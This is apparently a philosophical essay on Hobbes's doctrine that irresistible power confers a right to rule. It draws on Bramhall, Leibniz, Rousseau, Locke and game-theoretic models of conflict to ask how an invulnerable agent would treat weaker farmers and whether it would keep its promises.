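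Beasts will never grow up to be our equals, and Hobbes says that we get our right over them as we get it over people, by natural strength. In a war of all against all, a man may subdue or kill other men when it seems to serve his own good, so he may certainly do the same to animals. He may tame the useful ones and make perpetual war on the dangerous ones. Hobbes denied that this right came from scripture. If it had, he argued, people who lived before scripture would have been in a miserable position, since animals could have eaten them without doing wrong while they could not have killed animals for food. Nobody can make a covenant with a beast, because it does not understand speech, so no promise ever limits what people may do to it.

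An irresistible ruler would not need to bargain with us for his safety, just as we do not need to bargain with beasts for ours. But unlike beasts, we can understand commands, and Hobbes thought this difference important. Strictly speaking, he says, a ruler reigns by speaking, through precepts and threats, and not merely by making things happen. Stones and animals are therefore under God's power but are not his subjects. Atheists are not his subjects either, because they do not believe there is anyone to obey, and neither are people who believe in God but think he takes no interest in human affairs. Hobbes calls both groups God's enemies.

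### Whether anyone owes an irresistible ruler obedience

If some people are outside God's kingdom even though his power extends over them, then irresistible power does not by itself make everyone a subject. Byron (2021) builds his interpretation on this point in *Hobbes on Submission to God*. He argues that for Hobbes, dominion is the right to rule and a right is a liberty, so a being with dominion over others does not wrong them by anything it does, including commanding them. But a command obliges only those who have submitted. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines law as a command to someone already obliged to obey the commander, and people become obliged by voluntarily transferring a right. God's commands to an atheist are therefore rightful, but the atheist is not obliged to obey them as laws.

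On Byron's account, submission to God cannot be an ordinary covenant, because a covenant transfers a right to the ruler and God already has every right. Hobbes never explained what submission is instead. Byron reconstructs it as a sincere acknowledgement, in words or conduct, that God governs the world. This acknowledgement includes a promise to obey. Prayer and worship would count, but belief alone would not, because Hobbes usually held that belief is involuntary.

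Altini (2013), in *"Kingdom of God" and Potentia Dei*, compares God to a sovereign by acquisition, who rules by force and not by his subjects' agreement with each other. But he concludes that omnipotence gives a legitimate right to rule only if people voluntarily recognise it. Altini and Byron agree that people must do something before they become subjects. Altini thinks there is no right to rule until then, while Byron thinks the right already exists and only the obligation to obey is missing. Hobbes's text supports Byron here. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that dominion over all men belongs "naturally" to those with irresistible power, and he does not make this conditional on anyone's recognition.

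The main difficulty for Byron is the passage on obligation from weakness in *De Cive*. He points out that Hobbes left it out of both the English and the Latin *Leviathan*, and he takes this to mean that Hobbes had changed his mind. Chapter 21 of *Leviathan* is good support for this, since Hobbes writes there that no man has any obligation which "ariseth not from some act of his own". Jones, however, still reads *Leviathan* as grounding the obligation to obey and honour God in his irresistible power. Chapter 31 offers some support for that reading, since Hobbes says there that our worship proceeds from our duty, according to rules that reason gives the weak for honouring the more powerful. Byron could reply that these are rules of prudence, which tell people how to stay out of trouble.

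John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, attacked the *De Cive* passage in *The Catching of Leviathan*. He wrote that it was absurd and dishonourable to base our obedience to God on our weakness rather than our gratitude, when we owe him our existence. In a reply written about 1668, Hobbes said that he had written "to the same sense" in *Leviathan*. This suggests that he had not changed his mind, but it does not settle the matter, because the claim he then repeats from *Leviathan* is about God's right and does not mention our obligation. He also complained that Bramhall had misread his Latin, and said that the words about weakness meant "the necessity of our submission".

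If that is what Hobbes meant, then the obligation in *De Cive* is a fact about what frightened people will do, and hardly an obligation in the usual sense. A man who yields because he despairs of resisting no longer has it once he finds a good hiding place or stops being afraid. The two readings therefore differ less than they seem. Both imply that a person who has promised nothing does no wrong by defying an irresistible ruler, though Hobbes would call this very imprudent.

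How long people who submit stay obliged depends on why they are obliged. If the obligation is only fear, it ends when the fear ends. If it comes from a promise, it may outlast the fear, because Hobbes holds that a covenant made from fear in the state of nature is valid.

### Can power make an action just?

Hobbes made his strongest claim about irresistible power in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, part of a dispute with Bramhall about free will that began in Paris in the 1640s. "Power irresistible justifies all actions, really and properly, in whomsoever it be found," he wrote, and added that less power does not. Hobbes held that everything people do has necessary causes that go back to God. Bramhall objected that God would then be unjust to punish people for things they could not avoid. Hobbes answered that God's power alone is enough to justify anything God does. He cited the Book of Job, in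 which Job complains that he is suffering although he is innocent. God does not accuse Job of any sin, but asks whether Job has an arm like God's and where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes also mentioned that animals suffer and die although they cannot sin.

Bramhall replied that justice is the measure of power, not the reverse. He denied that God's will turns an unjust act into a just one in the way that fire turns whatever it touches into fire. He thought Hobbes had misread Job, whose sufferings were a trial of his virtue and not a punishment, and who in any case was not perfectly innocent. He also thought people owe even animals some justice and mercy, since the law of Moses forbids muzzling the ox that treads out the corn. In any case, he said, the brief pains of animals are vastly different from the endless pains of hell.

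Hobbes replied to that last point that the length or size of a pain makes no difference to whether it is just to inflict it. But he complained that Bramhall was making him say that anyone strong enough to escape punishment acts justly. He had said only that absolutely irresistible power puts its owner above all law, and no one but God has such power. He also held that God's power was enough to make a punishment not unjust, but was not God's reason for punishing one man more than another.

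The threshold of irresistible power answers the complaint that Hobbes was flattering tyrants, because a tyrant has to sleep and so the doctrine does not cover him. It is a weaker answer to Bramhall's main point. Hobbes can explain why the threshold matters. Someone whom all the others together cannot resist never had a reason to give up his right, so he never made a promise that his actions could break. If injustice means breaking a promise, he cannot be unjust. But Bramhall thought injustice meant more than that, and so do most people. For example, torturing an ox seems unjust even though it breaks no promise to the ox.

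The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the same point. In his *Reflexions* on Hobbes's book on freedom and necessity, he called it strange and indefensible to hold that whatever God does is just because nobody above him can punish him. In the *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, written about 1702–3, he argued that the principles of right are like the eternal truths of mathematics and logic. If so, no amount of power can change them, any more than it can make seven an even number. He adds that if a very powerful and very wicked spirit ruled the world, it would still be wicked, even if people had to honour it to keep it from doing worse.

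This example seems to me the most damaging one for Hobbes, because the spirit has all the power his argument could require. Hobbes could say that when we call the spirit wicked, we are reporting our aversion to suffering under it. But most people think that the spirit's victims would have a real complaint, and that it would be equally good if nobody were ever able to make it to the spirit.

Leibniz needed an account of justice that does not depend on power, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics* he defined it as the charity of the wise. Charity here means a love of others, a pleasure in their happiness and perfection, guided by wisdom. This account applies to powerful beings as well as weak ones, and best of all to God. But a Hobbesian can ask why a being that takes no pleasure in anyone else's happiness should care about it. Hobbes also compared the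 laws of nature to theorems, but his are about what people need to do to preserve themselves. A being in no danger could accept them all as true without needing to do anything they describe.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a different criticism in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argued that a "right of the strongest" is nothing more than strength. If force makes right, then right changes hands whenever force does, and anyone who can disobey with impunity may do so legitimately. Yielding to force is an act of necessity, or at most of prudence, and cannot be a duty. In his example, a robber who stops him in a wood can force him to hand over his purse. But if he could keep it, he would surely have no duty in conscience to give it up just because the robber's pistol is also a power.

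I think this objection is decisive against the obligation described in *De Cive*, and Hobbes had more or less conceded it when he explained that he meant necessity. It is less effective against his claim about the ruler's right. Rousseau begins from the premise that the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master always, unless he turns his strength into right and obedience into duty. That is Hobbes's own premise of natural equality, and it explains why ordinary kings want their subjects to feel a duty to obey. An irresistible ruler would not need them to feel it. Hobbes notices something similar about worship. He says in *Leviathan* that the purpose of being worshipped among human beings is power, because people obey a man more readily when they see others honour him, whereas God gains nothing by being worshipped.

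### If a right is only a liberty

A defender of Hobbes can answer many of these objections by saying that Hobbes's right of nature is only a liberty. Lawyers since Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist, have distinguished a liberty from a claim, which puts other people under a duty. On this reading, when Hobbes says that irresistible power carries a right to rule, he means only that the ruler owes nobody a duty not to rule them.

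On this reading, the doctrine does not imply that might makes right in the sense Rousseau attacked, because it gives nobody a duty to obey. Nor does it imply that whatever the powerful do is good. Hobbes allowed that a civil sovereign can act iniquitously, though not unjustly, and a defender of the doctrine could say the same of an irresistible ruler, or call him cruel. Leibniz's wicked spirit would then be as wicked as Leibniz thought, but it would not have broken any agreement.

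This liberty is hard to reconcile with how Hobbes derives it. He derives the right to all things from each person's need to preserve himself, and in the first chapter of *De Cive* he says that the right of protecting ourselves by our own judgement comes from our danger, and our danger from our equality. An irresistible man is not in danger from anybody. If the right comes from danger, it seems that he should never have had it, or at least should have lost it on becoming safe. He might still need to eat, and so have a right to some of the farmer's grain in a famine, but he could hardly believe that he had to enslave the farmer to stay alive. Being the judge in his own case doesn't solve this, because Hobbes says in a note to the same chapter that a man who claims something is necessary to his preservation, without believing it, may offend against the laws of nature.

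The problem is worse for God, who needs nothing and whom nothing could threaten. Hobbes treats fear only as the reason for giving up the right to all things, but in his own derivation fear is also the reason people have that right.

The defender's best reply is to drop the derivation from danger and say that anyone without an obligation has a liberty. The irresistible man has made no covenant and has no ruler above him, so he has no obligations and is at liberty to do anything. Hobbes sometimes argues like this himself. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, he says that God cannot sin, because whatever can sin is subject to another's law, and God is not. This repairs the argument if obligations can come only from promises and superiors, as Hobbes believed and Bramhall and Leibniz denied.

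This reading also gives the word "dominion" very little meaning, because the farmer, who has promised nothing either, has the same liberty against the irresistible man as the man has against him. The man may take the farmer's grain, and the farmer may hide it, lie about where it is, burn it or run away, all without injustice. If the farmer submits and promises to obey, he loses that liberty, but the man, who promised nothing in return, keeps his.

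## Which steps of the argument fail when one agent is invulnerable?

Hobbes's doctrine of irresistible power concerns what a man with such power has a right to do. Most of the nine steps from equality to a sovereign instead concern what people have reason to do, and a numerical example makes those reasons easier to check. The numbers here are invented. Different numbers would change the thresholds, sometimes by a lot, but the same reasons would disappear once one party could not be hurt.

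### Two equal neighbours

Two farmers each have a harvest worth 10, and either can attack the other. Fighting destroys part of the harvest, so the winner ends up with 16 instead of 20. The loser may lose his life or liberty along with his crop, so he ends up at −40. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 40 = −12. If only one attacks, surprise gives him a 0.7 chance of winning, so he can expect 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 40 = −0.8, and his victim 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 40 = −23.2.

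| One farmer's expected result | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 10 | −23.2 |
| He attacks | −0.8 | −12 |

A farmer who trusts his neighbour has no reason to attack, since he would get −0.8 instead of 10, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. But a farmer who expects an attack does better to attack too, since he would get −12 instead of −23.2. Attacking leaves him 10.8 worse off if his neighbour is peaceful and 11.2 better off if his neighbour attacks, so he should attack once he puts the chance of being attacked above 10.8/22, or about 0.49. Because of this motive, diffidence, two farmers who don't want each other's crops enough to fight for them may still fight if each thinks the other is about as likely as not to attack.

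Distrust of this kind spreads. Suppose that three people in ten attack for the pleasure of conquest. Most farmers would still hold back, because a 0.3 chance of being attacked is below their threshold of 0.49. But if another two in ten believe that a surprise attack wins eight times in ten, they do better to strike once the chance of being attacked passes 0.24, so they attack as well. Half the population now attacks, which is above the 0.49 threshold, so everyone else has reason to attack too.

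A common power can stop this by fining anyone who attacks. With a fine of 12, attacking a peaceful neighbour yields −12.8, and fighting a hostile one yields −24, slightly worse than the −23.2 from holding back. A farmer should now hold back no matter what he expects his neighbour to do. Any fine above 11.2 would work, since that is what a farmer who expects an attack gains by striking. Hobbes states this rule in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he says the punishment for breaking a covenant must be greater than the benefit people expect from the breach.

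### An agent that cannot lose

Now suppose an agent that wins every fight, whoever starts it, replaces one of the farmers. If the other farmer holds back, the agent gets 16 by attacking him and 10 by leaving him alone. If he attacks, the agent beats him and gets 16 anyway. The agent does not need to guess what he will do, and it has no reason for the fear that drove two equal farmers to fight. If it attacks, it does so for gain, the cause of quarrel that Hobbes called competition.

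The fine would still deter the invulnerable agent if anyone could collect it, so Hobbes's remedy fails only because no one can enforce it. A fine of 12 would leave the agent with 4 after an attack, and any fine above 6 would be enough to deter it. Deterring a frightened farmer would take a larger fine, because the farmer gains 11.2 by striking.

The agent would rarely have to fight, however. It can demand the farmer's whole crop and threaten to attack if he refuses. The farmer gets 0 if he complies and −40 if he fights, so he hands it over. The agent then has 20, which is better than the 16 it would get by fighting, because no grain is burned. The farmer has good reason to believe the threat, since the agent would rather fight for 16 than go home with 10. For the same reason, it has no reason to accept less than 6 of his 10. It can also demand more than the crop, such as his labour, up to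 the point where he would as soon fight and lose. The result is a kind of peace without any exchange of promises, but the payoffs give the agent no reason not to come back the next day.

All this assumes that the agent prefers 16 to 10. If 10 is all it can use, it gains nothing by taking more and may leave the farmer alone for good. Glory, Hobbes's remaining cause of quarrel, could still lead it to attack. So whether an invulnerable agent is dangerous depends on what it wants. An equal farmer is dangerous even when he wants nothing of his neighbour's, because he is afraid, so in this one way the invulnerable agent could be the better neighbour.

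### Strong or merely safe

The agent does better by attacking a farmer who holds back once its chance of winning, *p*, exceeds about 0.893, where 16*p* − 40(1 − *p*) equals 10. Hobbes's premise that no one is strong enough to gain from his strength therefore fails before the agent is completely invulnerable.

The argument fails for a single fight, at least. But someone who wins nine fights in ten and attacks one neighbour after another will more likely than not have lost by the seventh. So a bully may be right to attack today even though no way of life is safe for him. This is close to Hobbes's point that even the strongest could not expect to live out his natural time.

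The threshold depends heavily on how much the agent stands to lose. If the loser ended up at −1,000 instead of −40, attacking would be worthwhile only above odds of 0.994, and someone who would not risk his life for any gain would need to be certain of winning. If the agent instead lives in a fortress that nobody can enter, a failed raid only wastes some effort and leaves it with 8, so attacking is worthwhile from odds of 0.25. A weak raider whom nobody can reach may therefore have reason to go on raiding even if he loses three raids out of four, while a much stronger man who can be attacked at home has reason not to raid.

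Great strength and safety from retaliation are therefore different ways of escaping Hobbes's argument, and safety matters more. This fits his definition in *De Cive*, where people are equals because of what they can do to one another. But he usually wrote as if only the strong could be safe, which was a reasonable assumption for creatures with human bodies.

### How many others would it take?

Hobbes's weak people had another resource, confederacy. A simple way of putting this into numbers gives an agent of strength *s*, fighting a coalition of combined strength *k*, a chance of winning of

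*s*^*m* / (*s*^*m* + *k*^*m*).

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this formula for contests over prizes, and Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) considers it as a model of battles, elections, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. When *m* is 1, a side twice as strong wins twice as often as it loses, and when *m* is 2, it wins four times as often as it loses. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as Frederick Lanchester's standard equations of military combat assume.

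With the same stakes as before, the agent should attack a coalition once its chance of winning exceeds 0.893, which means at least 8.3 wins for every loss. It must be more than 8.3 times as strong as the whole coalition if *m* is 1, but only about 2.9 times as strong if *m* is 2. In the earlier group of ten, nine people have strength 1. If the stronger side always won, the tenth would need a strength of just over 9 to beat the other nine together. Under the formula, attacking them is worth the risk only once the tenth has a strength of about 75 if *m* is 1, or 26 if *m* is 2.

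The coalition needs only about one chance in nine of winning to deter an attack. Hobbes set the same modest standard in the second part of *Leviathan*: a group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not so plain as to tempt him to attack. The example also shows why people have to unite to get this protection. Suppose *m* is 2 and the tenth man has strength 3. He beats any one of the others nine times in ten, so attacking one person is worthwhile. But he beats two who reliably stand together only about 69 times in a hundred, so attacking them is not worthwhile.

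These figures hold the prize constant, which makes the coalition look safer than it may be, because nine farmers have more to steal than one. If the strong man could take all nine harvests with one victory, finishing with 80 if he won and still −40 if he lost, attacking would be worthwhile once his chance of winning reached 0.42. When *m* is 1, a strength of 6.4 would be enough. If the winner takes everything, a confederacy increases the reward for attacking its members as well as the difficulty of beating them.

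Under this formula, nobody is completely invulnerable. When *m* is 1, an agent a hundred times as strong as everyone else combined still loses about one fight in a hundred. But such a small risk of losing would not change the agent's behavior, so it would not protect anybody.

Hirshleifer had doubts about the formula because it implies that a side which puts no effort into fighting loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort at all. Two disarmed countries could then never stay at peace, because either could take all of the other's territory with a single soldier. Neither side would ever surrender, since a token resistance would always be worth making. He thought the formula fits an open battlefield with full information, but that elsewhere the outcome depends more on the difference between the two efforts than on their ratio. If so, a side that does not fight still keeps something,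 because the victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, and the losers can take refuge.

In one of his examples, two sides have the same fighting ability, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66 on the contest. The other does best to spend nothing, and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. People who faced an invulnerable agent would be in much the same position, though for a different reason. They would have no reason to resist and some reason to hide the grain, since invulnerability alone would not help the agent find it.

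### Why some anarchies last

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, later used the idea of decisiveness to ask when people can live without a government. By anarchy he meant a system in which people seize and defend resources with no regulation from above, each dividing his effort between producing and fighting. He called it a spontaneous order rather than chaos. It lasts only if fighting is not too decisive, so that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above what he needs to survive. Otherwise it gives way to hierarchy or to "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to anything. Hirshleifer (2009), in the book version of *Anarchy and its breakdown*, gave the open sea as an example of amorphy, because fish do not try to defend territories there. His examples of anarchy include gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, claim jumping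 in the California gold rush, and the fights of male elephant seals.

In the formula, decisiveness (*m*) determines whether a lead shrinks or grows over repeated contests. Suppose that in each round two rivals divide the available resources in proportion to their chances of winning, then spend the same share of their income on arms. If *m* is one half, someone with four times his rival's arms gets only twice the resources, so he has only twice the arms in the next round, and his lead keeps shrinking. If *m* is 2, the lead grows, and someone who starts with 10 per cent more than his rival has more than twice as much after three rounds and 21 times as much after five.

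This is a problem for Hobbes, who assumed that people without a government always remain roughly equal and inferred that no victory could end their war. The inference holds if fighting is not very decisive, or if the winner is still easy to kill in his sleep. If fighting is decisive and the winner can also protect himself, people who start out equal in every respect Hobbes mentions may end up with a master without anyone having made a covenant.

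### Order without a covenant

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein model a society in which everyone knows exactly who is stronger than whom. A stronger person can take anything a weaker one has without losing anything. Each person can use only a limited amount, and people do not form coalitions. A distribution of goods is stable if nobody wants to take anything from someone weaker.

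They proved that a stable distribution always exists by showing how to construct one. The strongest person takes whatever he likes best, the next strongest takes what he likes best from the remainder, and so on down to the weakest. If the goods are houses and each person can live in only one, the strongest gets his favourite house and the weakest gets the one left over. Under some further technical assumptions, this is the only stable outcome. It is also efficient in the economist's sense that no other distribution would make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off.

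So people can have order, and even efficiency, without a covenant, a sovereign or a war. The jungle differs from the state of nature mostly in what people know. Hobbes's rivals have to fight to find out who is stronger, so both can hope to win. In the jungle, the weaker person already knows that he would lose. Rubinstein remarks in his closing comments that a stronger person can then persuade him to hand over his goods without resistance, and that societies often have rituals that help people recognise relative power and avoid fighting.

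Efficiency is a weak test, which a world where one agent has everything and the rest have nothing can pass, so this result is not a defence of the jungle. Rubinstein called the article a rhetorical exercise about what economics teaches its students, and said he was not recommending the system. The result also depends on limited appetites. Without a limit, Piccione and Rubinstein say, the strongest would get everything.

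Even if the strongest agent has limited appetites, his indifference could do a great deal of harm. Piccione points out that when people also produce things, the strongest may make what he wants in a way that uses up materials the others need, even though another way would suit him just as well. He has no reason to look for the other way unless he cares what happens to the others.

Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, found that under slightly weaker assumptions about appetites and preferences, the model can also have stable distributions other than the one produced by choosing in order of strength. They attribute this to the rule that a person takes from others one at a time. That result offers the weak little protection here, because an invulnerable agent could take from everybody at once. In Rubinstein and Yildiz's *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*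 (2022), people must also justify their claims in some accepted language, for instance by being the oldest or the most skilled of those who want a house, and strength decides only among those who can. A rule like that would protect the weak very well, but the strongest person would have to accept it, and other people's acceptance does not give him a reason to.

Coalitions make the largest difference. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the strongest man can take a house without fear that the six other people who wanted it will kill him. The model therefore describes Hobbes's world without either of the ways he says the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. It fits life with an invulnerable agent better than life among human beings, except that it ranks everyone, whereas an invulnerable agent settles only who comes first.

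### The nine steps again

Suppose one invulnerable agent lives among farmers who are as equal to one another as Hobbes believed people are. The following shows which steps of his argument hold between the agent and the farmers.

1. **Equal ability.** This fails by hypothesis. The agent can claim a field, and no farmer can make the same claim good against it.

2. **Equal hope.** This fails too, though perhaps not at once. The farmers may have to lose a few battles before they stop hoping.

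3. **Shared desires make enemies.** The agent and a farmer may still want the same field. The agent can take it, but there will hardly be a contest.

4. **Distrust.** It becomes one-sided. The farmers have as much to fear as before or more, and the agent has nothing to fear.

5. **Striking first.** The agent already has no dangerous rivals, so it cannot defend conquest as a precaution. If it worries that the farmers will one day be able to hurt it, it has Hobbes's reason to strike, but then it is only ahead of them for the time being. The farmers gain nothing by striking first, because they would lose.

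6. **War.** The farmers have no will to fight the agent, and no assurance about what it will do. They live with a danger that Hobbes's definition of war does not quite cover, in which only one side could start a fight and only the other could lose it.

7. **Terms of peace.** The second law of nature tells each person to give up his right to all things as far as he thinks it necessary "for peace and defence of himself". The agent needs to give up nothing for either purpose, so it can keep the law without conceding anything. The farmers still have every reason to seek peace with it.

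8. **The covenant.** The agent has no reason from fear to join the covenant that the farmers make with each other. Promises between it and a farmer are also lopsided. The agent can compel the farmer to perform, so it can safely accept his promise to bring grain in the autumn. The farmer cannot compel the agent, and whether it would have some other reason to keep its word is a separate matter.

9. **The sovereign.** The farmers can set up a sovereign, and he can punish a farmer. He cannot punish the agent, so he cannot do for them what the fine of 12 did for the two neighbours.

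In theory, all nine steps still apply among the farmers, who are as dangerous to one another as ever, so they still need a common power. In practice, the agent's presence complicates this in two ways.

The invulnerable agent may take sides among the farmers. A farmer who can call on it for help is as safe from his neighbours as the agent is while it favours him, so he no longer has much reason to share a sovereign with them. The farmers remain equals only if the agent ignores them or treats them alike.

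Their commonwealth would also be weak by Hobbes's own standard. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he says that a large family living on its own is not properly a commonwealth unless it is strong enough "not to be subdued without the hazard of war". Where people are plainly too weak to defend themselves even when united, each may save his own life as he thinks best, by running away or by submitting, like soldiers in a small company surprised by an army. Any group of farmers, however large, is in this position next to an invulnerable agent. Their sovereign may keep them from robbing each other for years. But if the agent threatens one of them, he may go over to it, and on Hobbes's view he does no wrong to those he leaves behind. The agent could therefore break up the commonwealth by threatening its members one at a time.

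### Submitting to the agent

The farmers might do better to make the agent their sovereign. It could easily collect the fine of 12 from any of them, and nobody could bribe or overthrow it. Hobbes would regard this as ordinary dominion by conquest and would tell them to accept it. In the example, war among the farmers leaves each with −12. If the agent keeps the peace and takes a tribute, each has 10 less the tribute. They would gain by submitting even if it took the whole harvest and much of their labour.

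John Locke attacked this kind of reasoning in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He admitted that subjects of an absolute monarch have laws and judges to settle their quarrels with one another, but he replied that any master keeps his working animals from hurting each other because he profits by it. The subjects still have no security against the monarch himself. Locke compared submitting to him for safety's sake to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes and then thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. He thought a person was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men, because in the state of nature a person could at least defend himself on equal terms.

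The disagreement is partly about how much a ruler is worth. If the farmers would certainly end up at war without one, peace is worth a tribute of up to 22 to each of them. If the chance of war is only one in five, peace is worth at most 4.4. A small band that can settle its disputes by talking, as many foragers do, would be foolish to give up much for a ruler, while people in a civil war might reasonably give up a great deal. Locke thought life without a government was insecure and inconvenient, but not as bad as Hobbes thought it was, so he unsurprisingly thought escaping it was worth less.

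Locke's other point is harder to answer, because it concerns the calculation's assumption that the farmers know what the tribute will be. A ruler whom nobody can resist may raise it at any time, or may take the harvest and ruin people as well. If the ruler took every harvest and also ruined three farmers in ten, the average farmer would be exactly as badly off as in a war. Moreover, 100,000 enemies acting separately are very unlikely to all turn on everyone on the same day, whereas one ruler with that much power can ruin everyone by a single decision.

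In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that rulers do not profit by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's own strength and glory lie in the vigour of his people. This is plausible for an ordinary king, who would soon have neither taxes nor soldiers if he starved his peasants. But the argument assumes that a ruler's power comes from his subjects. An invulnerable agent's power does not, and if the agent is also self-sufficient, it doesn't need their taxes either. Such an agent lacks even the motive of Locke's farmer, who protects his animals because they work for him. Locke's objection is therefore stronger against an invulnerable agent than against the absolute monarchs he was writing about.

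Locke's warning is less useful as advice, however. He was addressing people who still had a choice, and he complained that those who give a ruler absolute power "have disarmed themselves, and armed him". Farmers who meet an agent that is already invulnerable did not arm it, and they cannot disarm it by refusing to obey. If they refuse, they get −40, and if they submit, they get whatever it decides to leave them. Locke would say they are still in the state of nature with respect to it, since they have no judge to appeal to. Hobbes would call them its subjects as soon as they promised obedience. Neither offers them a better option. The warning could have helped only earlier, while the agent's power still depended on what other people gave it or allowed it to take.

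## Would an invulnerable agent have any reason to keep its word?

Suppose the invulnerable agent promises to leave the farmers' fields alone next year if they build it a barn this year. Once they have built the barn, the agent could take the fields as well, and nobody could punish it. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, a character Hobbes calls the Foole raises a similar question. The name comes from the psalm in which a fool says in his heart that there is no God, and Hobbes's Foole adds that there is no such thing as justice.

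The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. He argues that each person has to look after his own survival and contentment, so he may as well break a covenant when doing so benefits him, especially when the gain lets him ignore "the power of other men". He asks whether it would be against reason to win a kingdom by unjust violence if nobody could hurt the winner for it. The winner in this example becomes invulnerable by breaking his word. The Foole also mentions Jupiter, who overthrew his own father and whom the heathens still took for the avenger of injustice, and a rule of English law under which a traitor's conviction lapses when he inherits the crown.

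### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

If two people in the state of nature only promise each other something for later, Hobbes does not count this as a covenant, so he need not explain why anyone should honour it. The hard case is when one person has already done his part, as with the farmers and their barn. Hobbes gives two arguments that the other person should then do his part too, for his own good.

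One argument is that an act that foreseeably tends to a person's destruction is foolish, even if some accident makes it profitable. A rebel who wins a throne could not reasonably have expected to win it, and other people learn from his success to do the same to him.

The other argument is that someone who breaks a covenant cannot rely on keeping the allies he needs to survive. Nobody in a condition of war can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit alone. By breaking his covenant, he declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, so no group will admit him except by mistake, or keep him once it notices the mistake. He perishes if the group casts him out, and otherwise he survives only through other people's errors, which he could not reasonably count on.

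Neither argument works against the agent with the barn. Its safety is not an accident, because the agent can foresee it as surely as anyone foresees anything. The farmers can cast it out of their society, but it will not perish. They may learn from it that treachery can be advantageous, but they cannot do the same themselves. Hobbes explicitly relies on the premise that nobody can survive alone, which is false of this agent.

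The two arguments still have some force against someone who is not yet invulnerable but hopes to be. A general who plans to betray his allies and seize a crown needs them until the last moment, and if the plan fails they will kill him. The Foole's question is about this kind of gamble. But the risk shrinks as the general gets closer to the crown, and once he can reasonably expect to succeed, Hobbes's point about foresight favours treachery.

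### How far the answer reaches

Many readers find the answer inadequate even for ordinary people. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, points out that the answer covers only cheats whom others can identify, and that Hobbes never asks what follows if the covenant-breaker is safe. In the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, Hobbes cut the words about the breaker declaring his opinion. Kiesselbach takes this as a sign that Hobbes knew where the argument was weak and could not fix it.

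By "safe" Kiesselbach means safe from discovery. An invulnerable agent is safe even when it breaks its word openly. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, separates these two kinds of safety using a story from Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king of Lydia and takes the throne. Vanderschraaf says the ring did not make the shepherd invulnerable, since a blind assassin with sharp ears might still have killed him. Unlike the shepherd, the invulnerable agent cheats openly. Hobbes's answer fits known cheats best, but it still fails here because exclusion does the agent no harm.

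Kinch Hoekstra defended a more modest version of the answer in "Hobbes and the Foole" (1997). He distinguished a Silent Foole, who keeps to himself his opinion that treachery is reasonable, from an Explicit Foole, who announces it, and a Flagrant Foole, who breaks covenants so blatantly that he might as well have announced it. On Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes is attacking the Explicit and Flagrant Fooles, and claims only that it is stupid to advertise such an opinion. This makes the argument much easier to defend. But the argument then barely applies to an invulnerable agent, which needs to be discreet only if it wants something from people who would otherwise trust it.

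Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, objects that Hoekstra overlooked the Latin word *insipiens*, which she takes to mean a madman rather than a windbag. Medieval illustrators of the psalm sometimes drew this figure as a crowned tyrant. Springborg does not claim that Hobbes had seen the pictures, but a tyrant suits the Foole's own examples better than a windbag does.

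Gregory Kavka tried to strengthen the argument in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). On his account, Hobbes's people choose rules to live by instead of weighing each act separately, and where disaster is possible they avoid it rather than calculate the average gain. A cheat who gets away with it nine times and dies the tenth would have done better with a rule against cheating. This reasoning is sensible for a vulnerable person, but an invulnerable agent faces no such disaster, so the principle gives it no rule against cheating.

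In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Jean Hampton reads Hobbes's reply to the Fool as a point about repeated dealings, in which a cheat gives up everything he might have gained by cooperating later. She saw that if people in the state of nature do well to keep their covenants, it is unclear why they should need a sovereign, and she suggested that they fight partly because they are shortsighted. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises both Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions, while agreeing with Hobbes that keeping covenants is rational. Hampton's is more useful here than Kavka's, because the cheat in her version loses other people's cooperation rather than his life, and an invulnerable agent could lose that cooperation too.

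### An agent that needs the others

Vanderschraaf explains the argument about repeated dealings with David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the favour once his corn is harvested, so the other will not help him. If they expect many harvests, each can have a reason to help, because a farmer who cheats this year will get no help in later years. Folk theorems in game theory show that, in repeated games, the threat of losing future cooperation can make it worthwhile to cooperate now, provided that the players care enough about the future.

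An invulnerable agent that is not self-sufficient may be in the same position. Suppose that farmers who work for it willingly produce 10 units of food a season and ask for 2 afterwards. Forced workers hide, dawdle and need watching, so forcing them yields only 6. If the agent pays as promised, it keeps 8 every season. If it refuses to pay, it keeps 10 this season and gets 6 in every season after that. By breaking its word, it gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later season, so it should pay if each season matters to it at least half as much as the one before.

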